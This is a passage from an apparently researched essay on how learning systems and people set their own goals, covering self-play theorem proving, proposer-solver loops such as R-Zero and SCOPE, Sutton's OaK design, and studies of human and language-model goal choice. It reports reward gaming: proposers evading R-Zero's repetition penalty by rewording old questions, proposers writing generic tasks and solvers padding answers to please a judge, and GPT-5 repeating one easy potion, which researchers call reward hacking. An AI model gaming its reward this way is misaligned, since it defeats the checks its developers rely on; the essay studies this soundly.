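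After about 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the theorems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But the comparison favors the small model, which was credited with every theorem it proved at any point in about 1,600 attempts, while it was training on those same theorems. The large model had four attempts at each. Self-play used a great deal of computing power to produce proofs, which can be useful in themselves, but it didn't make the small model better at mathematics in general than the large one.

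### When faulty problems get in

A loop can also go wrong because its problems have no definite answers. For instance, a program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order each time. Absolute Zero's filter runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. Pu, Weng and colleagues tested how much this filter matters by switching it off in *Survive or Collapse* (2026).

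Researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to predict the output of Python programs that it had written itself. In some runs, the reward for each answer depended on whether it matched the correct output. In others, each answer's reward was the share of the model's 16 answers to that problem that agreed with it. The researchers repeated the experiment in a small artificial language of 15 operations, in which every valid problem has exactly one answer.

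| Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 14% | 53% |
| Correctness | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Correctness | Off | under 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | Off | under 1% | 18–38% |

Even a solver that was never given the correct answers improved with the filter on, but every Python run collapsed without it. Agreement rewards failed in both languages because the easiest way to earn them is to give the same answer every time. If all 16 answers are 7 and the correct answer is 12, every answer still gets the full reward. Correctness rewards failed only in Python, where the training material filled up with programs with ambiguous output.

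Test accuracy was a poor early sign of the damage done by faulty problems that passed the filter. When the filter let through 5 per cent of them, the gap between agreement and correctness during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed. The solver still scored 65 per cent on the test when the filter let through 20 per cent, but only 0.4 per cent when it let through 40 per cent.

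Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more for stability than the design of the reward. In Bailey and colleagues' work, however, the proposer drifted into useless problems even though the solver could not earn a reward for a false proof. A strict filter keeps wrong answers out of the training material, but keeping the problems useful requires something else. Pu and colleagues' stable runs also levelled off. In one, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly until about step 440 by going over old problems, and then hardly at all. By the end of a run with the strict filter, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's problems were entering the training pool.

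### The same questions in new words

R-Zero, a 2025 system for mathematics problems in ordinary language, has no program to check its answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. According to *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), R-Zero's reward for the proposer is the smaller of s and 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that give the most common answer. Unlike Absolute Zero's reward, this one is highest when s is 0.5.

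But a badly worded question can split the solver's answers just as a hard one can, and the reward is the same in both cases. This resembles the noisy-TV problem with curiosity rewards. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, point out that games are better protected against this. Under the rules of chess, a player generally has to find a strategically demanding position to give its opponent a hard problem. No such rules restrict a question in English, so a proposer can settle on a few templates that reliably confuse the solver.

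R-Zero tries to prevent repetition by penalising questions that share too much wording with others in the same batch. Li and colleagues found that the proposer got around this penalty in two ways. It returned to questions from earlier rounds, which the penalty did not cover, and it changed the story while keeping the mathematics. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits became one about cars and wheels. Measured repetition fell while actual repetition rose. R-Zero's gains usually stopped or reversed after three rounds.

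Li and colleagues addressed this with a system that stored all earlier questions and compared the methods needed to solve them. Another model translated each question into a short program, with neutral names in place of the chickens and cars, and the system penalised programs that were too similar. A 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score was 42.6 before training, 49.1 with R-Zero and 52.6 after five rounds of the new method. The new method still used majority answers as labels, so wrong labels were probably not the main reason R-Zero stalled so early, though they could still matter in a longer run.

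Dineen and colleagues tried a cruder method, banning a random quarter of the model's vocabulary for each batch of questions so that the proposer could not keep using the same phrases. This raised the solver's average score by 4.4 points in a model with 8 billion parameters. It lowered the score by 1.8 points in a model half that size, although a milder ban raised the smaller model's score by 1.0. In the runs without a ban, nearly all the narrowing of the questions happened between the first and second of five rounds.

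### Self-play without a verifier

Many tasks have no answer that a program could check, and a majority vote doesn't help with an essay. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, replace the verifier with a measure of how much a hint changes the solver's mind. The proposer writes a question and a hint. The solver answers without the hint, and the program then calculates how probable the same answer would have been with it:

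δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token without hint) − log P(token with hint)]

If the hint halves the probability of every token, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. The proposer's reward increases with δ, with penalties for long hints and repeated questions. The solver then answers again with the hint, and training makes it favour the hinted answer over its original one, so that it learns to do without hints.

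Huang and colleagues argue that δ is large only when the question is hard and the hint supplies something the solver lacked. But δ measures only how much the answer changes, so a hint to answer in the style of a pirate could also make it large. They train the solver only on pairs from the lower half of the range of δ, which removes the most extreme changes but does not test whether the remaining ones are improvements. They also assume that hinted answers are usually better in order to prove their mathematical guarantee. Their reported gains include 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, and 5.21 points on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. The mathematics result is more reassuring because those problems have definite answers, so at least some of the changes must have been improvements.

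*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) replaces the verifier with a judge that has information the solver lacks. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article and uses it to write a task, such as a summary, a plan or a long explanation. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the same article and lists what a good answer should contain. The solver sees only the task and has to search for the information. Its main reward is the share of the list that its answer satisfies, and the proposer's reward is highest when that share is about half.

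After three rounds, the average scores on eight tests of open-ended work were as follows:

| Starting model | Before training | SCOPE | Training on about 9,000 curated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

The models also improved by 7.8 to 13.8 points on short factual questions, though they had not trained on any.

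The judge can do this because checking an answer against an article takes less ability than finding the information and writing the answer. But without a check that tasks were about the article, the proposer earned its reward by writing generic ones. The solver's answers also kept growing unless length was penalized, because the judge tended to score longer ones higher. Kwan and colleagues found that the judge's weak point was writing good lists of criteria, more than applying them. This is a serious limit for tasks like composing a beautiful chess problem. An article on chess problems might lead to a list that requires a single solution and no unnecessary pieces, and a dull problem could meet both criteria.

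Language models also graded the final tests, so the scores may partly reflect preferences the graders share with the judge. Three rounds is also a short test for this kind of method. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the proposer without a guide started producing many more solvable but unhelpful problems only after about 4 million attempts.

### Where the judgement comes from

The proposer sets the sub-goals in these language-model systems, most clearly in Bailey and colleagues' experiment. For one theorem about the sides of a triangle, their trained proposer suggested a version in which the sides were already in order of length. No person had asked for this intermediate step, which was sensible because a proof by cases needs that assumption. This is further evidence against the linking premise as it applies to sub-goals, because the proposer learned to set them from a reward formula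 that stayed fixed throughout the run.

The rest of the goal is fixed. Lean determines what counts as a proof, and the 3,323 theorems define success. The proposer can stop suggesting triangle problems if they no longer earn a reward, but it can't choose another branch of mathematics as more interesting or revise the guide's criteria for an elegant statement.

The guide's judgement comes largely from people. It is a language model, so it has learned from human mathematical writing which statements look natural. Bailey and colleagues also wrote its scoring rules by hand, after a long trial run in which they read the proposer's problems and looked for flaws to penalise. The researchers, rather than self-play, identified long lists of alternatives as a waste of time and wrote the rules to penalise them.

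The proposer in the maze used no human text, but it could only walk about and flip switches, so it had few ways to set a pointless task. In mathematics and ordinary language, a proposer can set far more problems that are difficult but useless, and every attempt to keep proposers setting useful ones has relied on human writing, a model trained on it, or rules that the researchers added.

Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because what makes a practice problem useful will change as the solver improves. They suggest, but have not yet tested, training the guide on the solver's own history, for example by giving high scores to practice problems that soon led to a proof of the original theorem. The guide would then learn which practice problems are worth trying from whether Lean accepts the solver's proofs, roughly as TD-Gammon learned the value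 of a position from wins and losses.

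## 2022 to 2026: designs in which the learner creates its own sub-goals

In their 1999 work on options, Sutton, Precup and Singh chose doorways as sub-goals for their agent to learn to reach. Sutton has since proposed a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge", in which the agent would find its own sub-goals while pursuing a fixed reward, without a designer to choose them or a second agent to write its problems.

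Sutton compares an agent creating its own sub-goals to play. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes a talk at MIT in which he showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and put the baby's questions into words, such as whether it could make a toy repeat its sound. Nobody could build in every such problem beforehand, so Sutton thinks an agent has to set them for itself.

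### One feature, five steps

*The OaK Architecture* (2025), the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's summary of the design, sets out five steps. A household robot, for example, might get a reward of 10 for each hot drink it brings to someone who wants one, and −1 for each step it takes across a jigsaw puzzle on the floor.

1. **Build a feature.** A feature is a number that describes one aspect of the robot's situation. The robot already has features for a closed gripper and for a mug shape in front of its camera. It combines them into a new feature, which is 1 when it is holding a mug and 0 otherwise.
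2. **Pose a sub-task.** The robot sets itself the problem of making this feature 1. It can do this when nobody wants a drink, as preparation for times when somebody does.
3. **Learn an option.** The robot learns how to get to the cupboard and pick up a mug, and to stop once it has one.
4. **Learn a model of the option.** The robot learns what to expect if it uses the option. From the sofa, for instance, fetching a mug takes nine steps, costs no reward and nearly always works.
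5. **Plan with the model.** When a visitor asks for tea, the robot combines "fetch a mug" with options for filling it and carrying it. It can compare this plan with others without considering every turn of its wheels.

The robot could then build further features from this one, such as "holding a full mug", and gradually form more abstract sub-goals. All five steps continue for as long as the robot operates, so it can also drop a sub-task that no longer helps its plans.

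The rewards of 10 and −1 never change. The robot makes fetching mugs a sub-goal only because this helps it earn a reward that somebody else chose. OaK therefore offers an answer to the learning question but does not address the question of choice.

### Tying a sub-goal to the main reward

*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) counts the main reward within each sub-task. Otherwise, a robot that practised fetching mugs might learn to drive over a puzzle in its way, even if the main reward penalised that.

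Their agent estimates the value of a state as a weighted sum of its features:

v(s) = w_1x_1(s) + w_2x_2(s) + … + w_dx_d(s)

The weight w_i is the amount that feature i adds to the expected return. For holding a mug, it is high when there are thirsty visitors and close to zero when the house is empty. In the sub-task for feature i, the agent receives the ordinary rewards along the way, plus a final payment when it stops in state s:

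z^i(s) = v(s) − w_i x_i(s) + w̄^i x_i(s)

The *bonus weight* w̄^i is one of the highest values that w_i takes. The payment is thus the estimated value of the stopping state, calculated as if this were one of the times when the feature matters most. If the option stops after K steps, the agent tries to maximize

E[R_1 + γR_2 + … + γ^{K−1}R_K + γ^{K−1}z^i(S_K)]

Suppose nobody wants a drink now, so the mug's weight is 0, but it has been as high as 5. Everything else about standing at the cupboard is worth 2. The payment for stopping there with a mug is then 2 − 0 + 5 = 7. The robot can take a short route of four steps, the first three of them over the puzzle, or a clear route of nine. With γ = 0.99, the totals are:

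| Bonus weight | Short route over the puzzle | Long clear route |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 96.0 | 94.1 |

The robot goes round the puzzle when the bonus weight is 5, but drives over it when the weight is 100, because getting the bonus five steps sooner is then worth more than the damage.

Without a bonus, the sub-task would be nearly the same as the main task, and solving it would probably teach the agent nothing new. A feature whose weight never changes isn't worth a sub-task either, because the agent can learn its value once and doesn't need to plan for times when it matters more.

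### Why ignoring the reward makes planning worse

Sutton and colleagues tested this on a grid of 72 squares that formed two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent started in one room and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Part of the first room was a field where each step gave a reward of -1. The best route went around the field and gave a discounted return of 0.99^17, or about 0.84.

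The experiment compared two options for reaching the hallway. One came from a sub-task that included the main reward, so it went around the field. The other took the shortest path, through the field. The agent learned a model of each option and of the four single moves by moving at random for 50,000 steps. It then used these models to plan a route to the goal.

Adding the option that went round the field made planning much faster than with single moves alone, but adding the shortest-path option made it slower. At each update, the planner calculates the result of every available choice and keeps the best one. A trip through the field is rarely the best choice, so the shortest-path option seldom changed the plan, but it increased the calculations per update from four to five.

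The advantage did not depend on a precise bonus weight. With a weight of 1, the agent went round the field, and with a weight of 100 it went through, as in the puzzle example. A weight of 10 gave something in between, and planning was still faster than with the shortest path.

In a larger test with four rooms and unreliable moves, options that counted the main reward again gave the fastest planning. Shortest-path options came second, followed by options based on the layout of the map. Option-critic came last, even though it learns its options directly from the main reward, without sub-tasks. Its options often failed to differ usefully from one another, and they looked almost random in places the agent rarely visited. Each option therefore needs its own goal as well as the main reward. Planning with single moves started slowly but finished with a slightly higher estimated value than planning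 with any of the options, though Sutton and colleagues caution that this difference may mean little.

As in 1999, the researchers supplied the sub-goals by choosing the hallways as the features to attain. The experiments therefore tested the last four of OaK's steps, one after another, on small grids, but not whether an agent can build useful features for itself.

### What OaK still lacks

Sutton told an audience at MIT that he could not show a large example of OaK, mainly because researchers still lack a reliable way for neural networks to learn continually. According to The Tech, he said researchers had needed one for 40 years. A network that trains on new experience tends to overwrite what it knew, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. It can also gradually lose the ability to learn.

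Continual learning matters so much to Sutton because of the *big world hypothesis*, the idea he and his former student Khurram Javed put forward that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents that are just as complex. An agent can therefore have only a rough picture of the world, and has to keep adjusting that picture to the part of the world it is in. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton called forgetting "totally curable" and described two remedies.

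One approach is to give each weight in a network its own step size, the number that controls how far it moves after an error. Suppose the household robot expects a return of 5 from some plan. A feature that has been reliable for months contributes 4, and a feature the robot has just created contributes 1. The plan brings only 3, an error of −2. If both weights have a step size of 0.25, each falls by 0.5. If the step sizes are 0.01 and 0.49, the old weight falls by 0.02 and the new one by 0.98. The estimate drops from 5 to 4 either way, but with separate step sizes the robot keeps nearly everything it had learned about the reliable feature. A slower process would learn the step sizes by checking which ones lead to better predictions of later experience.

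The other remedy is to keep adding new units with random weights. A network normally has this variety only at the start and loses it during training. Sutton and his colleagues have published one such method, continual backprop. Sutton hopes that combining the two remedies will produce far better continual learning within a couple of years.

OaK also needs ways to build new features out of old ones and to plan with a model made from them. Sutton said in the interview that nobody in the field had yet learned a model and then planned with it. Javed immediately narrowed this to models whose abstractions the agent had discovered itself. The correction was needed because DeepMind's MuZero learned a model and planned with it in 2019, including in chess and Go. But MuZero planned one move at a time and couldn't treat a series of actions, such as fetching a mug, as a single step in a plan.

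### Rewards from measured outcomes

OaK takes the main reward as given, but outside games someone has to supply that reward. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose basing the reward on measurements of the world. They predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience.

When developers train a language model on people's preferences, the people usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. They might rate a cake recipe just by reading it. Under Silver and Sutton's proposal, someone would bake the cake and report how it tasted. Other rewards could come from heart rates, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. An agent that learns from such outcomes could find a good recipe that every expert would have rejected after reading it.

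A single measurement would rarely capture what a person wants, so the user's feedback adjusts how the agent combines them. Suppose a person asks a health assistant to help them get fitter. The assistant tracks one score for fitness and another for sleep, and at first gives fitness a weight of 0.8 and sleep 0.2. After a few weeks the user complains of being tired all the time, and the weights shift to 0.4 and 0.6:

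| Plan | Change in fitness | Change in sleep | Reward before the complaint | Reward after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training | +10 | −4 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| Moderate training | +6 | +2 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

The assistant now prefers moderate training. Like the systems described earlier, this one has two levels, with user satisfaction as the outer criterion and a combination of measurements as the inner reward. The inner reward is no longer fixed, which partly answers the objection that a fixed formula cannot express what people want. But the assistant did not decide for itself that sleep mattered, since the complaint about tiredness came from the user.

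Feedback also works only if it arrives in time and the user notices the problem. A person can tell that they are tired, but may not notice that a plan is slowly damaging their knees. An agent that keeps changing after release also raises safety objections, since earlier tests may no longer apply to it.

TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* reports that Silver and Sutton date the start of this era to 2024 and AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by learning from its interactions with a proof checker. AlphaProof is a good example of learning from experience, but it doesn't show well how to ground rewards in the world, because a proof checker gives immediate, certain feedback, while a health assistant might wait months for noisy feedback.

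The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* agrees that agents should learn from what happens after training, but objects that the proposal neglects learning from people through language. One sentence from a neighbour can save a person years of trial and error. Javed accepted a version of this point in the Sequoia interview, saying that an agent's experience should include exposure to human culture. An agent could in principle learn to use advice because doing so brings reward, but it would first have to learn what the words mean.

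### An outer loop that finds the learning rule

Designers usually choose how an agent learns, as well as what it learns from. Tesauro, for example, decided that TD-Gammon's network should predict the winner and that each prediction should move towards the next. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) asked whether a program could discover alternatives to basic ideas such as value functions and temporal-difference learning.

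*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) gave a much stronger answer. Singh, who had searched through thousands of reward functions for simulated animals in 2009, worked on it, as did Silver. This time the researchers kept the rewards the same and searched for the rule by which agents learn from them.

The system has an inner and an outer loop:

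1. Each agent in a large population plays a game. Besides choosing actions, it makes some predictions whose meaning nobody has defined.
2. A second network looks at what the agent did, what it predicted and what rewards it got. It then produces targets for the agent's policy and predictions.
3. The agent changes its own network to get closer to these targets.
4. The outer loop changes the second network so that agents trained by it collect more reward.

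If θ stands for the numbers in an agent's network and η for those in the second network, the two loops are roughly

inner: θ ← θ + f_η(θ, experience)

outer: η ← η + β · (gradient with respect to η of the return that the trained agents collect)

Here f_η is the learning rule and β sets the size of each change to it. The agent's immediate training objective is to match the targets, so that objective changes whenever the second network produces different ones. Oh and colleagues found that the undefined predictions carried useful information about events some way ahead, such as large rewards or moments when the agent would be less certain what to do.

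Disco57, a rule the system discovered on 57 Atari video games, scored 13.86 on those games, better than any rule people had designed. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Because the outer loop had trained on the same games, Oh and colleagues also tested the rule on games it had not seen: ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels; Crafter, a survival game; and NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game. The rule worked well there too, and Disco103, a version discovered on a wider range of environments, was stronger still.

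These results weaken the argument that a fixed criterion must produce a fixed way of learning. But people chose the games, each game's score remained the reward, and the outer loop always evaluated a rule by how much reward its agents collected. The rule also stopped changing once the outer loop finished. This experiment doesn't fill the gap left by the hallway experiments either, because its agents did not have to set themselves explicit sub-tasks as in OaK.

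### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London in 2026. The company wants to build a "superlearner". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe this as a system that discovers everything through its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, without pre-training. Both work for Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company.

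Ineffable has ample money to try this. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In June it chose Google Cloud for its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on discovered learning rules, joined to run reinforcement learning. Kahn also lists Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on the spinning-top theory of games, among the new co-founders.

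Three of those co-founders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which needed human games to get started. A superlearner without pre-training would have to start without such help in a much larger world. Ineffable might manage this with curiosity rewards, discovered learning rules or carefully graded simulations, but it does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to work on the ideas behind OaK. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton as saying that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need a thorough reworking. Oak Lab eventually wants to run a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses, while the agent keeps learning and planning.

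Javed conceded in the Sequoia Capital interview that this is impossible today, since just keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably use more than 20 watts. Sutton reasons that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needs 2,000 watts now would then need 20. Somebody would still have to build the 2,000-watt agent, and Oak Lab does not appear to have published results either. Nichols (2026) reported in December, in *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*, that the lab's investors include Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Amplify.

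### Language models in the meantime

Sutton has called large language models a "dead end" for superintelligence, but they keep advancing, and OaK has not been demonstrated at large scale. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in November 2026 set sub-goals for each other without learning options or a model of the world in Sutton's sense, so OaK is not the only way to build a system that creates its own sub-goals.

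Sutton's best reply is that mathematics, like Go, has known rules. An agent can use a proof checker to find out exactly what follows from each step, so it never has to learn how its world works, as a household robot must. The 2026 proofs therefore don't refute Sutton's claim about agents in the physical world, but the grid experiments provide very little support for it.

Javed also objects to training on artificial data, because people have to decide which data is worth having. Experience with systems that write their own problems supports this, since the proposers kept drifting into useless problems until researchers or a model trained on human text guided them. When an interviewer pointed out that self-driving car companies train successfully in simulation, Javed replied that their engineers had to keep correcting the simulator whenever it differed from the road. Sutton and Javed want the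 agent to learn its own simulator and make those corrections itself.

The interviewers also asked why a model with fixed weights could not just keep notes about its user. Javed said that notes change what the model responds to but not what it has learned. He described people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but they relearn how over two or three years by watching their feet. It is hard to imagine written notes achieving this. Notes may be enough for many office tasks, though. Javed also acknowledged that the company Cursor already updates the weights of some of its coding models with user data. If other developers follow, language models may gain part of what OaK is meant to provide.

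Sutton's best-known argument, from his essay "The Bitter Lesson", could also count against OaK. It holds that methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually beat those that rely on researchers' knowledge. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models have features of both kinds of method, because they scale very well but depend on a finite supply of human text. OaK contains no knowledge about mugs or kitchens, but its division into features, sub-tasks, options and models is a researcher's idea of how a mind should work. A large network trained with a simpler rule might find a better arrangement by itself, much as the agents in Oh and colleagues' experiment found predictions that nobody had defined.

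Javed expects the new methods to perform worse than current ones before they perform better, and thinks large companies cannot accept such a stage. He may be right, but then outsiders could learn little about whether the idea is sound from poor early results at Oak Lab.

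## 2021 to 2026: how people and language models choose goals

Critics of fixed objectives compare machines with people, who supposedly set their own goals and revise them as they go. Most experiments on learning can't test this, because the experimenter sets the goal. Recently, some psychologists have let people choose what to work on and recorded their choices. Other researchers have begun to give language models the same freedom.

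### What people choose to learn

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested whether people follow their own learning progress, as Oudeyer's robots did. They had 382 people play an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, the player picked a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, one feature, such as the size of a flame, decided the answer. The next family also varied in a feature that didn't matter, and in the hardest learnable family the answer depended on two features together. In the last family, the answer was random.

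After 15 practice turns with each family, players had 250 turns to divide among the families as they liked. Each player received a dollar regardless of score. Ten and colleagues asked 196 of the players to learn as much as possible about all four families and told them to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no goal.

The players without a goal spent 33 per cent of their turns on the easiest family and 23 per cent on the random one. Those asked to learn spent 37 per cent on the random family, more than on any other. In this they resembled the agent that keeps watching static because the static is unpredictable. Still, 88 of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the players without a goal.

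To explain individual choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a score:

U = w_PC × PC + w_LP × LP

PC is the share of the player's last 15 guesses about that family that were correct, and LP is the change between the earlier and later of those guesses. The two weights differ from player to player. Suppose a player's recent record is as follows:

| Family | PC | LP | Score for a player who seeks difficulty (weights −1, 0) | Score for a player who seeks progress (0, 1) | Score for a player who seeks both (−1, 1) |
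|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Hard but learnable | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

A player who seeks only difficulty prefers the random family, but any player who also cares enough about progress prefers the family they can learn.

Even after a penalty for its extra weight, the formula with both terms best described 71 per cent of the players who had been asked to learn and 74 per cent of the others. Of the players who mainly followed progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly sought difficulty. Poli, Meyer and colleagues likewise found that people tended to stay in an environment while they were learning more from it (*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*).

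So a formula much like Oudeyer's intrinsic reward predicts a good deal of what people do when they are free to choose. The request to learn, only a couple of sentences long, moved the average weight on PC from 0.26 to −0.23, from a preference for easy families to a preference for hard ones. The average weight on progress barely changed. However, the players only chose among four activities that somebody else had designed.

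### Sub-goals that save planning

A person walking from work to an unfamiliar post office might first head for a café they know, because it is easier to plan the rest of the trip from there. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, proposed that people choose sub-goals this way in general, to save planning without making the trip much longer. They scored a plan to get from s to a sub-goal z by

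R(s, z) = −E[number of steps + planning time]

and added up the scores for each stage of the trip. The best sub-goals are those that give the highest total on average over all the trips a person might make.

For example, suppose a planner searches outwards through a city of square blocks until it finds the destination. There are 2d² + 2d + 1 street corners within d blocks, so finding a destination ten blocks away can require looking at 221 corners. If the planner uses a café halfway along as a sub-goal, it makes two searches of five blocks, which cover at most 61 corners each, or 122 in total. Even a café that makes the walk two blocks longer is worthwhile if looking at a corner takes as much effort as walking a block. The two six-block searches cover at most 170 corners, so the total is 12 + 170 = 182, compared with 10 + 221 = 231 without a sub-goal.

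Correa and colleagues tested this on 806 people, using 30 maps chosen at random from all 11,117 ways of connecting eight places. Each person made 30 longer trips around one map, usually seeing only the connections from where they were. They then said which place they would use as a sub-goal on various trips.

Planning effort predicted the answers better than two rival theories of ideal sub-goals, but a simple rule predicted them even better. The rule is to pick the place that the largest number of shortest routes pass through. It usually gives similar answers to the planning-effort theory, so people may be using the rule as a shortcut. People who set sub-goals less often tended to take longer routes, though the correlation was modest.

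On a map of four rooms, the places that lie on the largest number of shortest routes are at or near the doorways, which Sutton, Precup and Singh had chosen as sub-goals for their agent in 1999. A program could therefore find such sub-goals with a fixed formula. The experiment supports the critics' premise that people set sub-goals, but gives little reason to think that a trained system could not do the same. It did not test how people choose final goals, because the researchers chose every destination.

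### Invented games as programs

People also invent goals that nobody needs, such as getting a ball into a bin from behind a line. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) collected single-player games that people had made up and wrote each one as a short program that scores a record of what a player did.

For the ball and the bin, a program might check that the player holds the ball behind the line, then that the ball moves without anyone touching it, and then that it comes to rest in the bin. It gives a point each time the full sequence occurs. Like the reward for Bob's buttons, this reward needs some memory, because the ball's final position doesn't show where the player threw it from.

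Davidson and colleagues then built a model that wrote new programs of this kind. Human judges could not tell its games from games people had invented when the new programs came from parts of the program space where human games already existed. The result is weaker evidence about the model's stranger games.

This is good evidence that even playful goals someone makes up on the spot can be expressed as an exact reward, and that a program can generate new ones. But a program that scores throws into a bin doesn't explain why anyone would want to play that game.

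### Language models brew potions

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares 175 people with five language models in a game about alchemy. In each round, the player chooses one of six potions and then picks ingredients for it. Each potion has one correct recipe of two or four ingredients in a specific order, and some recipes give clues to others. Players get 12 practice rounds, then 144 rounds of free choice, then a surprise test on all the recipes. The researchers offered people no reward for learning the recipes.

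Four of the models were general ones, and the fifth, Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments. Each played the game 50 times in text form:

| Player | Correct in free rounds | Correct on the test | Chose the same potion again | Variety of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
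| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

The measure of variety is the entropy −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of rounds spent on each potion. It is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often.

People tended to learn the recipes gradually and then practise them in turn. GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and made the same potion over and over, so it scored well until the test asked about the others. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking. I would be harsh to call it a mistake, though, 

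because the instructions only described a game in which players create potions, and GPT-5 created one nearly every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse by any standard. It nearly always chose whichever potion was first on the list, and kept choosing it while failing to make it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception and learned all six recipes. When Molinaro and colleagues had it reason step by step, its variety rose to 1.70, about the same as people's. So training on fixed objectives doesn't prevent a model from exploring broadly when it has a choice. But Gemini's runs differed much less from one another than people did. Some people learned every recipe and others hardly any, while nearly every Gemini run ended with a perfect or almost perfect test score.

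Asking the other models to act like a student in a psychology experiment didn't change their behaviour much, and neither did replacing the potions with invented words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved when the potions became acrobatic moves, but still repeated its choices. A later model, GPT-5.4, played on a copy of the website people had used, with the same instructions. It chose the same potion again 84 per cent of the time, often after failing to make it.

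Molinaro and colleagues also used a fishing game to test when players give up on a goal. Players fill a net with one kind of animal, and lose everything in the net if they switch to another. On a scale where 0 is ideal and higher numbers mean holding on for too long, people averaged 3.2, Gemini averaged 2.5 and GPT-5 averaged 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, once in each. Centaur scored −1.7, which means it switched too readily. People do revise their goals, but in this game they did so too late, and Gemini came slightly closer to the ideal.

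These models are all older than the ones that proved major theorems in the autumn of 2026, and the researchers had set GPT-5 to reason as little as possible. The potion game offers only six goals, so it can't show what a model would do if it had to come up with its own.

### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.7, a body on a simulated island, with no task and no score. The island has platforms of different heights, a tall pillar called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The model reads their positions as text and can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things.

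Thirteen separate agents, all called Eko, spent 30 hours there. Every hour, the program put the objects back and cleared the model's conversation, but each agent kept a folder of its own notes. Each new session began with the single word "Begin".

Eight of the agents climbed the Spire, and four built towers of at least ten cubes. One spelled its name, set up the cubes as bowling pins, and used the ring as a basketball hoop. After throwing the ring into the sea, it built a heart out of stones as a memorial. Another spent 25 sessions in a row making pictures on the ground, each time checking its notes for a subject it had not done yet.

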